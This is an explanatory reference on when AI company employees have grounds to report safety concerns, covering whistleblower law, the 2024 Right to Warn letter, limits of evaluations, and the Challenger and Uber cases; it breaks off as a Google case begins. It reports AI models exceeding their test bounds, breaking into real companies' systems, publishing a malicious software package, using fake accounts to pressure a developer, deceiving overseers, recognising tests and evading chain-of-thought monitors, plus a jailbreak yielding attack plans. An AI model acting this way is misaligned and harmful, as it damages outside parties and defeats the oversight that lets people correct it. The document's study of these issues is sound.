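# Reasonable Suspicion and the Reporting of Concerns About AI Systems by Employees

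## What does it mean to have grounds for reporting a concern?

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it from the inside, usually at work. Many countries forbid employers to punish people for certain kinds of report, and lawmakers must decide how good a person's reasons have to be to qualify for this protection. Protecting every complaint, however careless, exposes companies and colleagues to false accusations, but employees rarely have proof, so a law that requires it protects almost nobody. This problem is especially hard for people who build and test AI systems. They are often the first to see that a model can do something dangerous or that their employer has skipped a safety step, but their evidence is often a test result that two competent colleagues would interpret differently.

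Suppose a tester at an AI company is running a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something harmful. This one tests whether a model due for release in eight days can help with cyberattacks. When the tester asks openly for help with an attack, the model refuses. When the tester uses a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the safeguards, the model still refuses in 37 of 40 runs, but in the other three it writes a plan for attacking a water utility's control software. The tester thinks the plans would work. A colleague thinks two would fail and is unsure about the third. The company's safety framework, its published account of how it manages severe risks, requires more testing if a model gives attackers "significant" help, but nobody has defined "significant". The manager has read the result, attributed it to chance and kept the release date. Nobody has lied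 or obviously broken a law. Should the tester tell anyone else?

The case is invented, but companies do get worrying results this close to a release. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned October debut. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on keeping to its authorised scope and on reporting its own actions. OpenAI had already slowed work on its Astra model in August until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra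 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Management acted on the evidence both times, but the tester's difficulty begins when management fails to act.

### Whom to tell, and what may follow

The tester can report internally, to a more senior manager, a hotline or the board, or externally, to an authority such as a regulator. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a person can complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. The tester can also report the concern publicly, by telling the press or posting about it online.

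A mistaken report does more harm through some of these routes than others. Inside the company, it may take up a few colleagues' afternoon. A report to an authority can lead to an inquiry into the company, though the authority can usually keep what it learns confidential. Published information can't be taken back, and a published account of a working jailbreak also shows attackers how to carry it out. Lawmakers therefore tend to protect the public route least. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would protect employees who report a danger to the appropriate government officials or within the company, but not those who report it to the media or a watchdog group. Bullock and Arnold (2025), who examine the bill in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, find this limit sensible because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee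 give technical secrets to a competitor.

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to someone for reporting a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, threats or, in AI companies, the loss of valuable shares. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, observes that existing laws tend to protect people only if their report concerns an eligible topic and they followed the established procedure for making it.

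Such protection mostly works after the event. A manager can still dismiss the tester, who then has a claim to bring, and the employer will usually offer another reason for the dismissal. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been posting about AI safety, and the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information in work with an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI spoke of a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three say that the company punished them for being outspoken (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A former xAI engineer also alleges that he was fired after raising safety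 concerns about the company's Grok model (Mullick, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, 2026).

We cannot tell from accounts like these who is right. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe another OpenAI dismissal, of a safety executive who had objected to a product launch, and argue that almost no one can prove it was retaliation. The company denied any connection and said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Our tester could expect a similar dispute over motive, as well as any argument about whether the three attack plans were worth reporting.

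### The three parts of a standard

An evidential standard sets what grounds a person must have before a report is protected, accepted or acted on under a rule. It specifies what the person must believe (the object), how firmly the grounds must support that belief (the strength), and the position from which the grounds are judged (the viewpoint). Under a law that protects anyone who "reasonably believes that the employer broke the law", the object is a breach of law and the strength is belief. The word "reasonably" sets the viewpoint as that of a sensible person who knows what the employee knew.

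With the same evidence, whether the tester has grounds to report also depends on what the report must be about. California's general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold in 2025 called the most important existing protection for employees of frontier AI companies, covers only reports of law-breaking. Under that rule the tester has very little to report. Bullock and Arnold illustrate this with a much more extreme hypothetical, in which evaluators are convinced that a new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, then misrepresents the test results in public. Even in that case, they write, it is highly uncertain that the company has done anything illegal, though a prosecutor might succeed with a charge after a disaster.

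The tester has stronger grounds if the concern is a breach of the company's own safety framework, because the tester can at least point to a clause and a round of testing that did not happen. Bommasani and colleagues use almost this example, a model released without following the protocol in the company's safety policy, to show that a plainly risky act may break no law. They suggest that lawmakers consider covering more than illegal acts.

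When employees must suspect a danger, much depends on how serious that danger has to be. Grassley's bill would cover a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An attack on a water supply is certainly a substantial danger, but it is debatable whether three plans, two of them perhaps faulty, make it a specific one. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would not cover fears of highly speculative future harm. The tester would find it even harder to meet the threshold in California's SB 53, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

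A person can be sure that a danger exists and still think the harm unlikely, because a danger is a chance of harm. An engineer who warns that a bridge could fail in a storm does not predict that it will. In the same way, the tester may be quite certain that the release carries some risk of a serious attack and still expect that no attack will come. A manager who answers "you can't show that anyone will be hurt" has replaced the tester's claim that there is a risk with the claim that harm will occur, which is far harder to support.

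Whether the tester has grounds to report a danger also depends on how strong the rule requires those grounds to be. If it requires only a suspicion based on facts, the tester easily meets it with three transcripts, a prompt that anyone can run again, and a clause in the framework. If it requires belief, the tester must have concluded that the danger is real, and may not have done so after hearing the colleague's objections. If it requires proof, the tester falls short, and probably would have even with 30 bad runs, because nobody has tried the plans on a real utility.

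Changing the viewpoint can reverse the answer even when the other two parts stay the same. If we judge by the tester's own state of mind, the concern is enough because it is genuine. A peer, meaning another evaluator with the same transcripts, might or might not share it, and in the example one peer has already disagreed. An outsider such as a judge may miss why a particular line in an attack plan is alarming, but may also know how things turned out, which the tester could not. Using an expert's viewpoint doesn't always make the standard harder to meet, since a specialist can find good reason for alarm in a transcript that looks like gibberish to everyone else.

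The required strength of belief is therefore, by itself, a poor measure of how demanding a law is. Sayidali and colleagues approve of the reasonable-belief standard in the current federal proposals, mainly because workers would need to believe that something is dangerous rather than illegal. Their example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They write that if an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee, however reasonable the belief.

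### Four thresholds and the words for them

People who argue over whether a concern has "enough evidence" behind it are often talking about different decisions, each with its own threshold. The lowest is for asking a question. A tester who asks "Why did we treat these three runs as chance?" isn't accusing anyone and needs no more than unease as a reason. The threshold for protection determines whether the law will protect the tester from punishment. The threshold for an investigation determines whether a company or an authority should spend time and intrude on people's work to find out more. The highest threshold is for a finding of wrongdoing, which can lead to someone losing their job, being fined or having their reputation damaged.

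Different people make each decision, and their answers can differ. A law may protect a report that no authority has reason to pursue, for example because the company has already withdrawn the model. An anonymous tip from someone with a grudge may deserve an investigation if its details check out. The most common mistake is to apply the threshold for a finding to one of the earlier decisions, as when a manager tells the tester to come back with proof before raising the matter at all. A decision not to release a model doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, so OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results alone.

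The legal terms, roughly from weakest to strongest, begin with a hunch, which is a worry for which the person can give no particular reason. Reasonable suspicion falls short of belief but rests on specific facts that the person can state. Reasonable belief, or the nearly equivalent "reasonable cause to believe", is an honestly held belief that a reasonable person with the same knowledge could also hold. The next level is proof on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Civil courts ordinarily require it before they find against someone. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

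"Good faith" means honest belief, whether or not the grounds are sound, so it does not belong on this scale. A tester who had misread the log files could report in good faith without any good grounds. Some laws, however, also require the belief to be reasonable.

On this scale the tester has a reasonable suspicion but perhaps not yet a reasonable belief. An investigator could sensibly start from that suspicion, but a law that protects only reasonable belief would not protect the tester who reported it.

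### The "Right to Warn" letter

These questions became urgent for AI companies in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher whose work included forecasting AI progress. According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", saw little change, and left in April. Kelsey Piper of Vox had seen the agreement in OpenAI's standard exit papers. In a passage that Willison quotes, she wrote that it barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned.

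Kokotajlo refused. He valued the shares at roughly $1.7 million and, in a discussion that simeon_c began on the forum LessWrong, estimated that they made up 85% or more of his family's net worth. He wrote there that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company in future and was not sure yet what he would want to say. Departing employees who signed the agreement gave up that ability before they could know whether they would need it. After the Vox report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it never would, and that it would release former employees from the clause. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

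On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind among the signatories; six of the thirteen withheld their names. The letter makes two complaints. The first is that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. In the terms used above, the law had the wrong object of belief. The second is that broad confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

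The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments: to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks; to set up an anonymous way of reaching the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation; to support open criticism, with trade secrets protected; and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. On the last, they accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it before going public. They referred to "risk-related concerns" without specifying how well founded a concern must be.

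The campaign's first specific allegation came from Kokotajlo, who said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He also said that some OpenAI employees believed the product contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft replied that the India tests had used no OpenAI models. Kokotajlo was alleging a breach of internal procedure that he had been told about second-hand, and the readers who had to judge the allegation were outsiders with no access to the records. The technology newsletter Platformer found the charges thin in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, but suggested that the agreements the employees had signed might have stopped them from saying more. If so, the public was judging the allegation without facts that might have supported it.

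## Why is it hard to tell whether an AI system is dangerous or a rule has been broken?

Outsiders could not judge Kokotajlo's allegation about Bing because they had no access to the records. Employees who have the records are often unsure too. They may be unsure what the model or the company did (uncertainty of fact), what harm could follow (uncertainty of forecast), or whether the conduct breaches a law or a commitment (uncertainty of norm).

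A tester who reads a log of a model breaking into a company's server may be uncertain about a fact: whether the server was built for the exercise or belongs to a real business. The AI company Anthropic had logs with this same uncertainty in 2026 and did not discover it for months.

Employees can know about a problem without being able to forecast whether it will lead to harm. Karl Koch, who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, describes such a case in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says that a leading company's monitoring broke after a major release and stayed down for three to four weeks. The engineers presumably knew about the outage, but they couldn't know whether anyone would use it to do harm. Koch thought the lapse was roughly acceptable at the time but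 would be "significantly less fine" in future.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, mentions a case of uncertainty about a norm. Anthropic changed its responsible scaling policy, which is its safety framework, a couple of days before launching a major model. Labenz found this odd but not necessarily wrong. An employee who knew every relevant fact could still have wondered whether a company breaks a commitment by rewriting it.

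An employee who says "I'm not sure this is serious" may have any of these doubts, and each needs a different remedy. Logs and repeated tests can settle a question of fact. A lawyer, or whoever wrote the safety framework, can help with a question of norm, but our tester can't learn what the company meant by "significant" help by running more tests. Forecasts are the hardest to settle, because often the only conclusive evidence is the harm itself. Many of the fears insiders voice are forecasts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen sources say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast, a claim that no log can confirm or refute.

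### What a test result can support

A test that finds a dangerous ability shows that the model has it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. If a model gives dangerous help in 1% of runs, a tester who does 40 runs has about a 67% chance (0.99^40) of seeing none. At 95% confidence, 40 clean runs rule out only rates above roughly 7%. To have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs, and a popular model can answer that many requests in minutes.

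Extra runs also don't help if the testers never thought of the situation in which the model goes wrong. Anthropic admits in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its audits before release gave no warning of how badly its model Claude Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds. When its researchers later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The earlier audits had found only milder forms of this behaviour. The rate would probably be lower in a fixed exercise, because in these runs an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke the model.

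Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, reports in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that leading models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A good result could therefore mean that the model is safe or that it behaves well when it detects a test. Anthropic and AISI faced this problem after a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

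A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. In every run of Anthropic's new exercise in which a model did serious harm, the model had correctly written that some part of the situation was fake. A tester who reports such a result may be raising a false alarm about a model that would have stopped in a real system. But models can't reliably tell a test from a real system, so dismissing the result could mean missing a warning.

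### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. An employee who wants to know why a model did something will usually start there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that companies invest in reading this reasoning, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as companies change how they build models. Korbak and Balesni are two of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed.

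How much an employee can infer from a model's written reasoning has changed within 2026. In March, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. The results were reassuring because a model that can hardly control what it writes while reasoning can hardly hide anything there. By November, Pachocki, Wang and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, wrote in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that they expected models to become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent, though they called their own measures imperfect.

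In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), explains two of the findings. Without writing down any working, one recent model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student more than half an hour, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take a few minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when told to. AISI gave no data on how often models do this in ordinary use, so its results don't show that models are already hiding things from their developers.

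These results weaken the inference that if a model's reasoning contains nothing suspicious, the model meant no harm. An employee had better grounds for that inference in March than in December. The employee also can't look up how often it fails, because many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are "poorly understood" (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). AISI still judged in May that the existing techniques largely work for today's systems, so an employee isn't careless to rely on them, even though they can't provide certainty.

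### The Anthropic test incidents

Anthropic faced all of these difficulties in one set of logs in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and two days later Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

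The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, had built the environments. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this.

The three models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs, and it got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It then searched for the target online and broke into a stranger's system.

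Mythos 5 went furthest. It wrote a malicious software package and worked for hours to publish it on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. At one point it tried to find money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

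### What staff could have known, and when

The earliest of these runs took place in April, so the evidence was in the logs for about three months. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January, so that evidence had been in the logs for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

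Someone who opened one of these logs in April would have expected to see a model attacking a company, because that is what a successful hacking test looks like. They would also have read that there was no internet access and had no reason to doubt it. The research model's log was especially hard to judge. Anthropic suggests that its automated monitor might have missed the case because it is hard to tell from the log alone that the model had harmed anyone. The monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model had not eventually noticed the harm and written about it.

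The other logs contained clearer signs. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that the company it was attacking was real. A reader who reached that passage could have searched for the company's name and found its website. The passage and the website together would have given the reader a reasonable suspicion, as this reference uses the term. To form a reasonable belief, the reader would only have needed to check whether the test machine could reach the internet.

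In one step of a log of nearly 1,900 steps, Mythos 5 also wrote that the package library "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step, it wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not acceptable, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The rest of that log might well have reassured a reader. Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly described them that way in about 1% of its steps. The model's explanations also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic tested on the log. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the model's written reasoning and about 50% when it could not. A human reader might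 be harder to persuade, but these results suggest that a newcomer who opened the log halfway through could have been more alarmed than a colleague who had followed the exercise from the start.

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of having a reason to look. Before that, nobody had a reason to read these seven runs among so many, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have exposed the fault sooner. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins either.

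An employee who doesn't know how a test is supposed to work can't tell a design choice from a fault. An open internet connection, for example, may be intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that in the AISI test that involved fake accounts, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The connection was legitimate, and the problem was the model's conduct. AISI afterwards restricted internet access and began to monitor its tests in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

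Finding the break-ins did not explain why the models had carried them out. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values because, it said, the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had said about them.

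In new experiments, researchers replayed the Mythos 5 log from a point just before the model committed to the malicious package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went outside the permitted bounds stayed at about 45%. The model always abandoned that route only when the researchers stated outright that the system was live.

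An Anthropic employee who read the July report might have thought it too favorable to the model. Anthropic's September findings largely support that view, but in July the employee could have offered only an interpretation of some written reasoning, against the company's published one. The September findings are not final either. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its tools for examining the model's internal workings only "weakly" suggested that the model had unstated doubts. The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how far to trust a model's account of itself.

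An earlier decision would have been even harder to challenge. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to accept limits, for instance by rewarding it for giving up on an impossible task, and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of its conduct, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between past training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. An engineer who objected at the time would have been citing a small drop in test results that could easily have been noise.

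An employee who discovered the incidents would also have faced the other two uncertainties, about forecast and norm. The malicious package did limited damage because PyPI removed it in under an hour, and Anthropic believes that all fifteen systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Nobody could have counted on that when Mythos 5 published the package. It would also have been hard to tell whether a rule had been broken. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Anthropic didn't know that its tests could reach outside systems, and it is unclear how the law would treat a model's intentions, so the employee could have had evidence of real break-ins and still been unable to name an offence.

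### Why colleagues may not settle the doubt

People who are unsure about something at work usually ask a colleague, but in an AI company the colleague may not be free to answer. Labenz describes the account of a former OpenAI employee who left with a largely favourable view of the company, but who often could not tell the person sitting next to him what he was working on. This secrecy protects valuable research, but it also means that one employee may know about a worrying result and another may know that the safeguard against it has failed, without either learning what the other knows.

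Dividing work between companies has a similar effect. Anthropic and Irregular each ran part of the tests, and Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between them. Koch adds that employees of outside evaluators may not be allowed to use an AI company's internal reporting system. Their employers also have a reason to keep quiet, because the AI company can refuse them access in future.

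Colleagues can mislead one another by seeming calm. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study that found AI workers keep quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they fear for their reputations. A worried employee then concludes from the silence that the others have seen the same evidence and found it harmless, and the others may be drawing the same conclusion from that employee's silence. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

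Colleagues who seem calm may still be worried, so their silence is weak evidence that a concern is unfounded. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government, which claimed that workers at leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Those workers, and the employees whose fears Mills reported two years later, may have seemed untroubled in meetings.

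Colleagues who discuss a concern sometimes still disagree about it, because experts do too. For its May 2026 report, AISI interviewed 25 specialists from AI companies, government, nonprofit organisations and universities. They disagreed about whether watching a model's actions is enough to prevent harm, and about whether honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, produce meaningful evidence. A tester whose concern rests on a honeypot could therefore hear from one respected specialist that it is serious and from another that it means little. This disagreement doesn't make the tester's concern unreasonable, but it means a manager can easily find an expert who isn't worried.

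The last obstacle is the fear of raising a false alarm. Colleagues may lose patience with an employee who does so and be less willing to listen the next time, when the danger could be real. Koch paraphrases one insider who found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones and saw a risk of "escalating minor issues into major crises". If the model is due for release in eight days, waiting for better evidence is also risky, even though it can seem the responsible choice.

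### What insiders say about their own judgement

The insider's remark comes from a survey of employees at leading AI companies by AIWI, which also runs a service that lets insiders consult outside experts. Koch gave interim results in The Cognitive Revolution interview, recorded before August 2026. About half of the respondents had low confidence in their ability to assess risks. None was confident that government would understand a concern or act on it. Some 55% did not know about the whistleblowing policies that their companies said they had. Over 90% could not name any organisation that supports whistleblowers.

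Only the first of these results directly measures doubt about the evidence. The others describe obstacles to resolving that doubt. An employee who can't tell whether a test result is serious could ask a regulator, an internal reporting office or a support organisation, but all respondents doubted the regulator, many did not know of their company's own reporting policy, and most did not know of the support organisation.

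The figures are rough because the survey was still open when Koch described it, and AIWI had sent links through its own network before adding a public call for responses. People who know a whistleblower organisation, or who choose to answer its questions, may be more worried about safety or more distrustful of their employers than their colleagues are. But they probably also know of more support organisations than most, so the true share who can't name one may be higher than 90%.

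Koch didn't say how many people responded when he presented the results, so even "none" is hard to interpret. If 20 people answered and none trusted the government to act, up to about 14% of all insiders could still trust it, by the same arithmetic as for a clean run of tests, and that assumes a random sample. AIWI has also invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a survey it developed with Coventry University. AIWI promises a report, but no final report or sample size appears to be public, and it is unclear whether this is the survey Koch described or a later one. An AI company could check the 55% figure against its own staff by asking them whether they know where to find its policy.

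## What happened when engineers warned before they could prove it?

Engineers in other industries have had the same doubts as the insiders in AIWI's survey, and some later learned whether they had been right. The most complete record is of the space shuttle Challenger, because almost everyone who argued about its launch the night before later had to explain themselves under questioning.

### Challenger, 1986

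On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, heard that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. NASA planned to launch the next morning. Each joint between a booster's segments had two rubber seals, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) that sealing a joint with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

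Boisjoly had examined boosters recovered from earlier flights. On the coldest of these, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past the first seal on both boosters and blackened the grease behind the seal. But a flight launched at 75°F (24°C) had leaked too, as someone pointed out on the conference call with NASA that evening. Boisjoly answered that the warm flight had leaked much less. His case that cold made the leaks worse therefore rested largely on a comparison of two flights, along with some bench tests and what he knew about rubber.

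He was sure that the cold was bad for the seals, but when people on the call asked him to put a number on the danger, he said he had no data to do so. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get better measurements of how well the seals sprang back. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, still recommended that NASA not launch with the seals below 53°F, because nobody knew what would happen outside the range of past flights.

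Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. That evening the NASA managers responsible for the boosters questioned the recommendation to wait. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under it the shuttle might not fly until April. Lund testified that he and his colleagues then tried to find a way to prove that the motor would not work, and couldn't. He realised only days later that this reversed the usual requirement.

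The switch mattered because whichever side had to prove its case would lose. Thiokol could not show that the seals were safe or that they were unsafe at 26°F (−3°C), the temperature forecast for launch time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that his company had found the effect of temperature "inconclusive, and therefore they recommended a launch". Under the usual rule, an inconclusive result would have been a reason to wait.

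The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, noticed a flaw in what the engineers had tried to prove, which was that the seals would fail in the cold. On the actual flight one joint failed and five held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. Nobody had asked the engineers to prove that a seal might fail, which they had good grounds to believe.

The managers had some evidence. In two tests at 30°F (−1°C), an O-ring had sealed properly, though in a test device rather than a real joint. Other tests had shown that an O-ring could still seal with large pieces cut out of it. The managers also thought the second seal was in position to hold if the first leaked. A reasonable person could have found these arguments reassuring, but they did not address Lund's point that nobody had flown in such cold.

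Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision among themselves. They returned to the call and recommended a launch. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

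The objection went no further up the launch decision chain. Mulloy considered it a matter for his own level and did not mention it when he spoke to the shuttle programme's manager late that night. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, did not pass it on either. Four senior officials, including the launch director, told the Commission they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

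Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Commission traced the loss to destroyed seals in a joint of the right-hand booster. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position against their engineers' views to accommodate a major customer.

The Commission also found that the problem long predated the cold snap. The joint had been badly designed from the beginning, and managers at NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the flaw as an acceptable risk. In July 1985, NASA formally restricted launches because of damage to a seal, but Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. By then the damage was so familiar that his project did not log it as an anomaly, so the system for following up anomalies never picked it up.

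### Uber's self-driving cars, 2018

In November 2017, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit nearly caused a crash. Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, wrote a report and urged the team to investigate, but was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to Packt. On 13 March 2018, he emailed the head of the unit and six other executives and lawyers. The news site The Information published the email that December.

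In the email, which Fortune (2018) quotes, Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that the backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel in case the software failed, had to take control every one to three miles. He listed several incidents that he said nobody had promptly investigated, including one in which a car had driven along the sidewalk. He added that some of the drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained.

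Unlike Boisjoly, Miller had a count of how often things went wrong. But he was counting dents and near misses, and predicting a death from those still required a forecast. No self-driving car had yet killed a pedestrian, so nobody could have known how many dents to expect for each fatal crash.

Uber's cars were already on public roads and would stay there unless someone gave the company a reason to remove them. Miller thought the number of incidents was reason enough. The person who answered his November report seems to have thought that incidents this common didn't need investigating. The same count can support either conclusion if nobody has decided beforehand how many incidents are too many.

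Uber had recently begun to let one backup driver work alone, and Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He did not ask the company to end the programme.

Five days after the email, an Uber car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver, alone in the car, had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber stopped testing on public roads and later resumed with new safety protocols, Gizmodo Australia reports. Miller left the company the month of the crash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

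The crash closely matches the warning, since Miller had complained about the backup drivers' behaviour and training and had asked for a second person in each car. A second person might not have prevented it, though, and the crash came only five days after the warning, too soon to show that the executives would have ignored him. The November report is better evidence that they would have, because Uber had four months to act on it, but the account of how the company responded is Miller's own.

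### Chatterjee v. Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, warned about a scientific claim, so no crash would show whether he was right. In April 2020 Google researchers announced an AI system, later named AlphaChip, for arranging the large components on a computer chip. They said it could produce layouts in under six hours that were "superhuman or comparable" to existing ones. Chatterjee had a doctorate in the field, and part of his job was to evaluate whether the system could be sold.

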